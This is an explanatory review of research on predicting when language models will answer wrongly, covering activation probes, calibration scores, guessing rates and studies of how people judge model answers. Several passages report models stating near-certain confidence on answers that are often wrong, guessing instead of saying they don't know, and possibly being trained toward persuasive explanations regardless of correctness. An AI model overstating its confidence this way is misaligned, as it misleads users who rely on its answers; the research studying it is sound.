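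When Kale translated the trivia, maths and logic questions into Marathi, calibration error rose by no more than 0.051. The error was far larger on the local questions, which suggests that the rarity of the facts matters more than the language of the question, though Kale notes that the two sets differ in other ways too. One local question is which city the politician Bacchu Kadu was visiting in 2023, and the reference answer is Solapur. A politician presumably visits many cities in a year, so some answers marked as confident errors may have been true.

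AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, covers 42 topics in six subject areas. Jackson and colleagues found that the top-scoring models in the six areas came from three developers. The test doesn't require models to state their confidence, so it can't measure calibration by subject. Its main score penalises wrong answers but not refusals, though, so the result suggests that the model least likely to mislead someone about law may not be the best choice for medicine.

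### Reading a model's state before it answers

A warning that a model will be wrong is most useful before the model has written anything, since a program could then search the web or pass the question to a larger model. The simplest way to get a warning is to ask the model, as Kale did, but researchers with access to the model's internals can also look there for signs of a coming error.

As a model reads a question, each layer of its network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates something from these numbers. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built one to predict whether the answer would be right:

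1. Give the model a question and record the activations at its last token, before the model writes any of the answer.
2. Let the model answer, and mark the answer right or wrong.
3. Repeat this for many questions, then average the activations for those it got right and, separately, for those it got wrong.
4. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction that points from "wrong" towards "right".
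5. Score a new question by how far its activations lie along that direction.

If *h* is the list of activations for the new question and *μ* is the midpoint of the two averages, the score is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$$

The score is not a percentage, so it has no calibration to measure, only discrimination. They trained the probe on trivia questions and tested it on other subjects without retraining. For comparison, they asked each model for its confidence, and they trained a separate program to predict success from the text of the question alone. These are AUROC scores averaged over six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters:

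| Questions | Probe | Asking the model | Text of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Maths word problems | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The program that read only the text did slightly better than the probe on trivia but much worse in most of the other subjects. It had probably learned which kinds of trivia question are hard, which helps little with questions about cities or birth years. About 160 questions were enough to train a robust probe, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000.

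Asking the model how confident it was was usually the worst way to predict its errors. Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence did no better than chance on questions about trivia, cities, people and medals. The main exception was Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums, where asking scored 0.91 and the probe 0.84.

The probe failed on maths word problems. Probes trained on the word problems themselves did reasonably well, so the activations seem to contain some information about success in maths, but in a different direction from the one for trivia. Part of the failure may also arise because success on a word problem depends on steps the model hasn't taken yet, whereas its success at recalling a birth year may be largely settled once it has read the name.

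The probe can also miss small errors about well-known people. One of Mistral 7B's highest-scoring wrong answers gave the birth year of A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, as 1892 instead of 1882. Its highest-scoring right answers included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" scored lower than those they answered wrongly. So the score seems to reflect how much the model knows about a person, which is a poor guide to whether it has the last two digits of a date right.

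### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

A probe might work because a model has information about its own knowledge that other models lack, or because some questions are hard for every model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training two models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict from MMLU questions alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the models could also see the answers, Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did, probably because it had learned more of the material.

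This is evidence against special access, but it is weaker than the percentages make it look. Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would have scored about as well. The two models may have tied because neither could predict much from the question.

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct from the model's activations at the answer's first token. The classifiers were right about 75% of the time in six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The baseline was high here too, since always guessing the more common outcome (correct or incorrect) on the trivia questions would have been right 57–74% of the time, depending on the model. The best classifiers beat that by 5 to 22 percentage points. Asking the models before they answered whether they would be right beat it by at most 7 points,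 and in two cases not at all.

The probe's advantage over the text-based program shows that activations contain useful information that the program missed, but not that only the model has access to this information. A question about an obscure village is hard for most models, and another language model may well be able to detect that. Xiao and colleagues made use of this by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the past successes and failures of eight models. Given a question and an answer, it predicted whether Gemma3-27B was right with an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.738 for Gemma's stated confidence. It transferred well to new models but less well to new sets of questions, where it needed some marked examples to restore its calibration.

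### Familiar names and unfamiliar details

A probe may partly detect whether the model recognises a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) studied small Gemma models using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features that are often easier to interpret. They found some features that became active for athletes, films, cities and songs the model recognised, and others for names it didn't recognise.

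These features affect how the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues artificially strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined to answer questions about people it had information about, and strengthening the "known" feature led it to make up facts about people it had no information about.

Such a mechanism can fail because a model may recognize a name without knowing every detail about the person. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a likely example. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one that he didn't write. They explain that Claude tends to decline by default, and that features for familiar names suppress this tendency. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model could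 not recall one of his papers.

If models usually decide whether to answer by how familiar the subject is, their warnings will work best for obscure subjects and worst for obscure facts about famous ones. Li tested 201 models and found a similar gap in recall. When the subject was famous, the models recalled names much better than years. Nobody seems to have measured how often familiarity with a subject leads current chatbots to give a wrong answer without a warning.

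### Confidence after the answer

It is easier to predict whether a model is right after it has answered. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoCal, a method that reuses the model's attempts at problems during training. Developers often improve a model at maths by having it attempt thousands of problems while software checks the results. CoCal uses those attempts to train a small separate network to predict from the model's activations for a finished answer whether the answer is right. CoCal doesn't change the main model, so the model's own stated confidence doesn't improve.

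Ni and colleagues tested CoCal on the open model Qwen3-8B. When the model had to state its confidence along with each maths answer, its confidence averaged 97%, but it got about 60% of the answers right. CoCal reduced the calibration error from 0.34 to 0.10 and raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.90. Generating ten answers and measuring how often they agreed also had an AUROC of 0.90, but it took about nine times as long as generating a single answer. CoCal added less than a thousandth of a second.

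On five sets of factual questions, CoCal, trained only on maths, had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for asking the model how confident it was and 0.74 for comparing ten answers. One version of CoCal had a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.32 for comparing answers. PopQA, whose subjects range from popular to obscure, was among the hardest cases for stated confidence. Qwen3-8B got 22% of its questions right but stated an average confidence of 95%.

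CoCal transferred from maths to facts, while the probe in *No Answer Needed* failed to transfer from facts to maths. This may be because CoCal uses the finished answer, but the models, training data and maths problems also differed. Ni and colleagues tested a version that uses only the question. It was less accurate but gave its estimate 100 to 1,000 times sooner, so it could be good enough for deciding whether to run a search.

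A model's internal state just after it answers a question can also predict how it will judge that answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer more than 7,000 trivia questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct. Gemma answered yes for 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. A probe on the activations just after each answer predicted which wrong answers Gemma would later reject with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of outward signs, such as stated confidence and the probability of the answer's words.

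This shows that Gemma's later verdict was largely settled before anyone asked for it. The 96% measures how well the probe predicted that verdict, not the share of errors the activations reveal, and Gemma missed two-thirds of its errors. When it did reject a wrong answer, it nearly always tried another. Across all the questions, a second attempt raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%.

### How often current models guess

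A model that can sense a likely error still has to act on it. Artificial Analysis measures this with its guessing-based hallucination rate, the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model guessed. The rates from late 2026 differ enormously:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
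| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The first figure is from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The others are from the firm's October article on Gemini 4 Carbon and its current results page. Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it replies. Carbon guessed more at high effort than at medium, so the settings may explain some of the gap between the Gemini models and the other two, but an increase like Carbon's is far too small to explain all of it.

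Even the most knowledgeable model on the list guesses more often than not when it doesn't know the answer. On the results page, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). It was therefore wrong on about 12% of the questions, or about 57% of the 21% it didn't get right.

Two models that answer equally many questions correctly can guess at very different rates. In the original 2025 test, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but Grok 4's guessing rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. As a result, Grok 4 was wrong on about 39% of all the questions and GPT-5 on about 49%.

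OpenAI's models have improved since then. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. The higher rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean that the newer model is worse, because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the questions in October. It removed questions that were public or that nearly all models got right, revised ambiguous ones and added new ones. Dropping easy questions should hardly affect the rate, which is based on the questions a model misses, but the new and revised questions could change it.

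A low rate doesn't prove good judgement either, because a model might also be declining questions it would have got right. Checking this requires knowing what the model would have answered each time it declined. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) obtained those answers by splitting the task into two steps. Each model first chose an answer to a multiple-choice question and stated its confidence. It was then asked whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

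All four models in the main test withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, but only by 3 to 22 percentage points. They withdrew between 6% and 83% of their answers, depending on the model and the questions. A model that withdraws 83% of its answers would do well on the guessing rate but would also withdraw many right answers.

The models' stated confidence was only weakly related to whether their answers were right. It better predicted whether they would withdraw an answer, so they did act on it to some extent. The probability a model assigned to its chosen option predicted correctness better than its stated confidence did (AUROC of 0.62–0.80 compared with 0.51–0.68), but chatbot users normally can't see those probabilities. Kumaran found the same mismatch between stated confidence and correctness in four reasoning models, including on difficult questions without multiple-choice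 options.

More accurate confidence might not be enough to fix this, because the small models Moon tested barely followed a stated threshold even when he told them how likely they were to be right.

### Questions with a flaw in them

Sometimes a model should decline to answer because of the question itself. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on such questions, drawn from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others are maths problems that lack the information needed to solve them. The right response is to say what is wrong or missing.

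Larger models were not much better at this than smaller ones. Models with extra training in reasoning were worse, declining 24% less often on average, even in maths and science. A carefully written instruction helped but didn't solve the problem. Reasoning training usually rewards a final answer that matches the reference, so a model may learn to give one whatever the question. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the low guessing rates of the Gemini 4 models show that models that reason can also decline to answer, at least on factual questions.

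A question can also be answerable but misleading. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage of about 37 words. The passage lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points. In separate conversations, the models rated how difficult each problem was on a scale from 1 to 10, without solving it. These are the results by the rating of the original problem:

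| Model's rating of the problem | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 67% | 49% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 68% | 53% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59% | 49% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38% | 32% |

The models' difficulty ratings identified the hardest problems but didn't predict success at all across the easier half. Overall, the correlation between rating and accuracy was only −0.19. The passage reduced accuracy most on problems the models had rated as easy, partly because they had answered more of those correctly without it.

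They also rated the problems as slightly easier, by about 0.2 points, when the passage was included, although they got more of them wrong. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the models showed no sign of detecting the trap. Their answers also looked no worse with the passage. The final answer still followed from the written reasoning about 85% of the time, and the models were about as likely to repeat the same answer in five attempts as they were without the passage. Those repeats are a weak test of confidence because Akimitsu used a setting that makes a model choose its most likely words each time.

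Akimitsu didn't invite the models to decline, so the experiment measures only whether they could predict when they would be wrong. It also provides little evidence about recall, because the problems contained all the information the models needed.

### Answers with many claims

Nearly all of these experiments use questions with one short answer. For a broad question, a single confidence score is ambiguous and doesn't show which claims a reader should check. A score of 90% for a biography with 20 claims could mean that the expected number of true claims is 18, or that there is a 90% chance that all 20 are true. The second meaning requires about 99.5% accuracy per claim if errors are independent.

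Predicting errors before the model answers is also harder, because the facts in the answer aren't yet determined. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained a probe to estimate a model's knowledge of a subject from its activations for the subject's name. The estimates correlated with the model's accuracy on questions about the subject and with the share of correct claims in open-ended text the model wrote about it. Such a probe could warn a user that a biography is likely to contain many errors, but it couldn't identify them.

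Finding individual errors requires a score for each claim. Mohri and Hashimoto's method gets one by generating more answers and counting how many of them contain the claim. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask the model about each claim separately instead. Software splits the text into claims and writes questions that each claim would answer. The model answers these several times, and the software groups answers that mean the same thing. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the score is

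$$H = -\sum_{\text{groups}} p \ln p$$

A score of zero means that every answer agreed. ChatGPT gave three different birth dates for the economist Mark Bils, which would score ln 3, or about 1.1. All three were in 1958, so the year would score zero. The method can therefore show that the day is doubtful and the year isn't. But it misses errors that the model repeats consistently, and asking several questions about every claim in a long report takes a lot of computation.

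The most promising results come from probes that read activations while the model writes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a language model with web search to label made-up names, dates and citations in long answers, then trained probes to detect them from the activations. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe's AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which also requires generating extra answers to the same question.

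An AUROC of 0.90 could mean, for example, that the probe flags 70% of the false details and 10% of the true ones. In a report with 200 such details, of which 10 are false, it would flag 7 false details and 19 true ones. A reader who checked only those 26 would miss the other three errors.

This kind of probe needs access to the model's internals, so in practice the developer has to provide the warnings. It also checks only for invented details, so it would miss omissions and conclusions that go beyond the evidence.

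## Studies of whether people can predict or detect errors

Most chatbot users can't see a model's internal state, so they have to use their own judgement. Before asking, they can predict from the question and their past experience with the model whether it is likely to be right, and look elsewhere if it isn't. After reading the answer, they can also use its wording, its sources and whether it makes sense to try to detect mistakes. People have some skill at both, but they also rely on clues that have little to do with accuracy, such as the length of an explanation.

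### Generalizing from one answer to another

People learn what a model can do by trying it. Someone who sees it answer a university physics question may also trust it with school maths, but conclude nothing about Japanese literature. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such inferences. They showed each participant a question from one of 79 tasks, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles, and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then showed how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate.

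For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the second estimate was the same as the first. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a program to find pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates, and weighted the rest of the survey towards those. This gave them more examples of people generalizing, but the full set overstates how often people do so.

People generalize from a model's answers in fairly consistent ways. BERT, a small language model, was given the text of two questions and whether the model being judged got the first one right. It could predict whether someone's estimate of that model's performance on the second question would change, with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a prediction based only on whether the first answer was right. BERT estimated that people would change their minds 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.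 Difficulty seemed to matter too. A right answer to a basic question about colour would probably not affect expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong one might.

A language model's answer to one question is a less reliable guide to how it will answer a related one than a person's would be, because language models are less consistent. A person who fails an easy question will probably fail a harder one on a related subject. In one example, Llama 2 70B read about players swapping positions on a soccer team and correctly named one player's final position, but failed a nearly identical question about another player. People who had seen the right answer had become more confident that the model would get the other question right.

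### How a stronger model can do worse in use

An ordinary benchmark gives every model the same questions, but users choose their questions partly according to what they think a model can do. Vafa and colleagues express a model's accuracy in use as

$$\text{accuracy in use} = \sum_x h(x \mid f)\,t(x, f(x))$$

where *h* is the share of a user's questions to model *f* that are question *x*, and *t* is 1 if the model answers *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A better model has more correct answers, but it may also change *h* by encouraging people to ask questions it can't answer.

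A more capable model can give people a smaller share of right answers if they overestimate what it can do. Suppose two models can do arithmetic perfectly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who finds that the weaker model can't do calculus will give it only arithmetic, and every answer will be right. A user who sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem may assume that it can do all of maths. If that user asks it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of the answers will be wrong.

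Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's performance:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum \left[\,t\,b + \alpha(1-t)(1-b)\,\right]}{\sum \left[\,t + \alpha(1-t)\,\right]}$$

Here *b* is the estimated belief that the model will be right, and α is the weight on questions the model gets wrong. With α at 1, which represents a user who wants to be at least 50% sure, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. With α at 99, which represents a user who wants to be 99% sure, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, and the small model Alpaca 7B had the highest, 0.392.

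Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can cause false confidence when mistakes are costly. But with α at 99, the score almost entirely measures how much people doubt the model on the questions it gets wrong. The scores imply that people would give both GPT-4 and Alpaca slightly more than a 60% chance of being right on those questions. The scores don't account for how many questions each model gets wrong. GPT-4 gets fewer wrong, so it could still give people fewer wrong answers overall. The beliefs are also BERT's estimates, not choices people made, and a gap of 0.013 from 500 sampled pairs may be due to chance. The calculus example shows that a stronger model can do worse in use, but the scores are weak evidence that GPT-4 did.

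*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, argues that a model with high average accuracy can be hard to use productively if people can't tell where it is weak.

### Judging a question by how hard it is for people

One way to predict whether a model will succeed is to ask whether a person would. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested how much people rely on this, using 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82% right, and the average person got 67%. ChatGPT did no worse on the problems that people found hard than on the rest.

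Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that more people got wrong, but human difficulty didn't affect its performance at all. For every 10-point increase in the share of people who got a problem wrong, participants lowered their estimate of a random person's chance of success by about 6.5 points and of ChatGPT's by about half as much, 3.2 points. They also lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one.

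In a further experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and saw after each choice whether the answer was right. The success rates were:

| | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that are easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Problems that are hard for people | 23% | 66% |

The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. But after 60 rounds, many participants chose the AI for both. Dreyfuss and Raux explain that once people see the AI do well on hard problems, they infer that it must be better at easy ones too. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) describes a similar mistake, in which people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

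The AI's presentation affected how many participants made the mistake of choosing it for everything. When it had a name and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them, 34% did so. When Dreyfuss and Raux described it as a "black box" and removed the human touches, only 15% did, and the share who found the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. Choosing the AI for everything still gave an average success rate of 66%, compared with 72% for the best policy, while choosing people for everything would have given about 51%.

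People also react to how strange an error looks. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, an answer about where to install the seat is understandable, while one about baby food is bizarre. People who saw the stranger errors lost about 75% more trust in Dewey, and 39% of them chose to receive a link to it afterwards, compared with 49% of the others. Yet most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so a strange error was weaker evidence of incompetence than it would have been from a person.

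#### A test with diagrams

It is less clear that surprising errors change what people do. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. Depending on the group, the tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

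Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, which was not significantly different from the 25 cents bid by those who had seen errors on complex ones. However, errors on simple diagrams lowered people's ratings of how useful AI was to them significantly more than errors on complex diagrams did. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. The pattern was easy to see in this study because the diagrams appeared in order of complexity.

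Bids also varied only slightly with the number of errors. Someone who expected the tool to succeed 90% of the time should have been willing to pay up to about 45 cents, and someone who expected 50% up to about 25 cents. That is a difference of 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6. Participants had to write their own prompts, though, so they may have bid cautiously because they doubted their own ability as well as the tool's.

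#### How well human difficulty predicts errors

People are sometimes right to assume that hard questions are hard for models. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on sums, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and rearranging text or data. They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on people's estimates of how likely an average person was to fail. All the models became less accurate as difficulty increased, and the correlation was high in every case except BLOOM on sums.

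Zhou and colleagues found almost no level of difficulty at which people could safely trust the models. None of the LLaMA models reached 60% accuracy, even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty, but still made mistakes on easy questions of other kinds. Compared with GPT-3.5, it improved mainly on medium and hard questions. Models sometimes failed on problems like "Add 3913 and 92", which would surprise someone who had seen them add two 50-digit numbers.

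Dreyfuss and Raux may have got different results because of the range of questions. Zhou and colleagues used sums with 1 to 100 digits, and almost any person or model that makes mistakes on sums will do worse on the longest ones. School maths problems vary much less in difficulty. How hard people find a question may therefore help to separate very easy questions from very hard ones, but be of little use for predicting which of two ordinary exam questions a model is more likely to get wrong.

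These models are old, but more recent evidence also links human difficulty with model error. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people and Gemma 4 12B tended to struggle with the same kinds of everyday reasoning, with a correlation of 0.89 across categories. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments more accurately when human experts had rated those outcomes as easier or more feasible to predict. The experts' ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did.

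Failures on easy questions have continued too. *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a Universitat Politècnica de València press release about Zhou and colleagues' study, states that the mismatch between what people find difficult and what models get wrong remained a problem in OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes leading systems as excelling on difficult benchmarks but still failing at some basic tasks.

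### Where users think models fail

For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 ChatGPT users between February and September 2024, mainly about gender bias. When asked about accuracy, participants said that errors often occurred on highly specific or technical topics and that ChatGPT was more reliable on simple, logical or general questions. One said it worked for a few lines of code but not for niche queries.

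Whether they were right depends on what "specific" means:

| Possible meaning | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| The subject is obscure | Usually lower when models answer from memory; search can narrow the gap |
| The answer must be exact | From memory, lower for years than for names; with search, dates were as accurate as other table cells |
| The question uses technical terms | No association with errors in GPT-4o |
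| The prompt gives more detail | Often higher, if the model would otherwise have to guess |

The participants' belief best matches the results on obscure subjects. It is a poor guide to the reliability of current models with search, which can find most of the well-hidden single facts in BrowseComp but still make at least one error in about four out of five long tables. A user who sees a request for such a table as simple and general may trust the result too much.

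Their experience may also have been misleading, because people notice only some of the errors they encounter. Several participants said they recognised mistakes when they knew the subject. A programmer will soon find out that a piece of code doesn't work, but may never learn that an overview of Roman history gave a wrong date. This would make technical errors seem more common, relative to errors in general answers, than they are. Gaba and colleagues collected recollections and did not measure accuracy, so the interviews can't show how large this effect is.

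### Checking an answer

Users can also catch an error after the model has answered. Zhou and colleagues showed people questions with the models' outputs and asked them to judge whether each output was correct, incorrect or an attempt to avoid the question, or to say they were unsure. Participants often accepted wrong answers as correct, even on questions they could recognise as hard. The models made more mistakes as difficulty increased, but participants didn't reject more answers.

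Only easy sums and a wider range of anagrams had both few model errors and few errors that people missed. An anagram can be hard to solve but easy to check. Finding a word in "ngiotuq" may take a while, but anyone can confirm that "quoting" uses the same letters. Another task was to name the largest city less than 98 km from Altea. Checking an answer requires a map and the populations of all the other cities in range, which is nearly as much work as answering from scratch.

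So the effort of checking an answer may matter more than the difficulty of the question. Most participants were not experts, and someone who knows the region around Altea might see at once that the answer is wrong. But people often ask a chatbot because they don't know a subject well.

### People's confidence and the model's

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much information about a model's accuracy reaches the reader. In their first experiment, 122 people each saw a model's explanations for its answers to 40 questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They did not see the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. The researchers used those probabilities to calculate the model's own confidence, then compared it with the participants' estimates.

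| Model | Type of question | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. The models' probabilities were a much better guide, but the explanations conveyed little of that information. A model could assign nearly equal probabilities to two options and still write a confident paragraph in favour of one of them.

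People also trusted the answers too much. For GPT-3.5, their estimates had a calibration error of about 0.29, mainly because they gave high probabilities to answers that were often wrong. The choice of questions may have exaggerated this. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover the full range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants who reasonably expected the accuracy a chatbot has on ordinary questions would have been overconfident on these. The selection also included many questions on which the models were very unsure, which probably made the models' confidence a better guide to which answers were right.

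#### Expertise

Participants who thought they knew a subject were no better at judging the answers. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on similar questions, and compared those who expected to get more than half right with those who expected less. For GPT-3.5, the AUROC was 0.600 for the more confident group and 0.579 for the less confident group, with no evidence of a real difference. Calibration was also similar.

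The interviewees who said they could spot errors in familiar subjects could still be right. Steyvers and colleagues measured how much people thought they knew, and few of their participants were likely to be specialists. The median participant expected to get only 30% to 45% of the questions right, depending on the topic. A doctor reading about a drug she prescribes every week would probably do better, but the experiment didn't test professionals.

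#### Longer explanations

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement such as "I am somewhat sure", about nine words in all.

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. The extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with none, which is not a meaningful difference. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people were using length itself as a sign of accuracy.

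They also suggest a reason models write this way. Developers often train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer detailed ones. That training could reward persuasive explanations, whether or not the answer is right. The experiment measured how people react to explanations and didn't test this theory.

### Making doubt visible

The second experiment also varied how much doubt the explanations expressed. People gave the highest estimates when the model wrote "I am sure", lower ones for "I am somewhat sure", and much lower ones still for "I am not sure". People understood these phrases well enough that they could be useful if models used them at the right times.

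To estimate the benefit, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence. For example, when the model had assigned its answer a low probability, they kept only the ratings from people who had read "I am not sure." In these ratings, people's calibration and discrimination were both clearly better than with the standard explanations, but not as good as the model's.

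This was a simulation based on existing ratings. Steyvers and colleagues used those ratings to choose the cutoffs between low, medium and high confidence, though they found that the exact cutoffs made little difference. People in real use might react differently, perhaps by taking "I am not sure" more seriously once they learned that it was a dependable warning. The method also needs a good confidence score, and asking a model how confident it is often produces a poor one.

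Warning people more accurately about doubtful answers did not help them choose correct ones. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also had to choose an answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer to those questions was right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't change this, because people could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the right one. Outside an experiment, they could look up the answer or ask someone, so a warning could be more useful than these results suggest.

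### Contradictions, sources and warnings

In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues with 308 people, explanations made participants rely more on a model's answers, right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the answer came with sources. Sources may help because readers can check them, but a link could also falsely reassure a reader who doesn't open it.

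Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested whether a video of less than five minutes could make people more alert to contradictions. The videos presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and some participants saw no video. In a first study with 470 people, those who watched the companion video were more inclined to believe that models have mental capacities such as intentions.

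In a follow-up, 604 people also used a model's responses to look up facts. Those who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent responses. This fits with Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that people made better choices when an AI seemed less human. Both results suggest that a fairly simple change in presentation can make people more careful.

Noticing contradictions does not always reveal errors, though, because a response can contradict itself and still reach the right answer, and a wrong birth date can be consistent with the rest of the response. Chen and colleagues note that people in Kim's experiment were more sensitive to a response's consistency than to its correctness. The video may therefore help people notice errors that make a response visibly inconsistent, but do little to help them notice a plausible false date or an item missing from a list.

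None of these changes taught people which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. Another approach is to make the model's errors easier to predict. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) describes early work on making models decline to answer when their confidence is below a threshold, and on judging that threshold partly by the results on questions that people find easy. The aim is for the model to answer correctly or reply "I don't know" within a range of simple questions. Users could then trust it within that range without guessing which easy questions it might fail.

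### Predicting the effects of breadth and topic rarity

None of these experiments both varied the breadth of a question or the rarity of its topic and asked people to predict how accurate a model would be. Some of the results are still relevant to what people would probably expect.

The closest evidence on topic rarity comes from Zhou and colleagues' questions about cities. They measured difficulty by how well known the city is, because this matched people's expectations of difficulty better than the alternatives. Models were less accurate on questions about less popular cities. Someone who thinks a model probably can't answer a question about an obscure town, because few people could, would therefore tend to be right when the model answers from memory.

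However, participants in that study estimated how well people would do, not models. They expected an average person to fail nearly all of the harder city questions. A question about cities near Toronto had a difficulty rating of 92 out of 100, and one about cities near the much less famous Akil had a rating of 99.9. Those ratings are too close together to show whether people would expect a large difference in a model's accuracy. Judging a model by how hard a question is for a person could also make people too pessimistic when the model can search the web, because it may quickly find a fact that would take a person hours.

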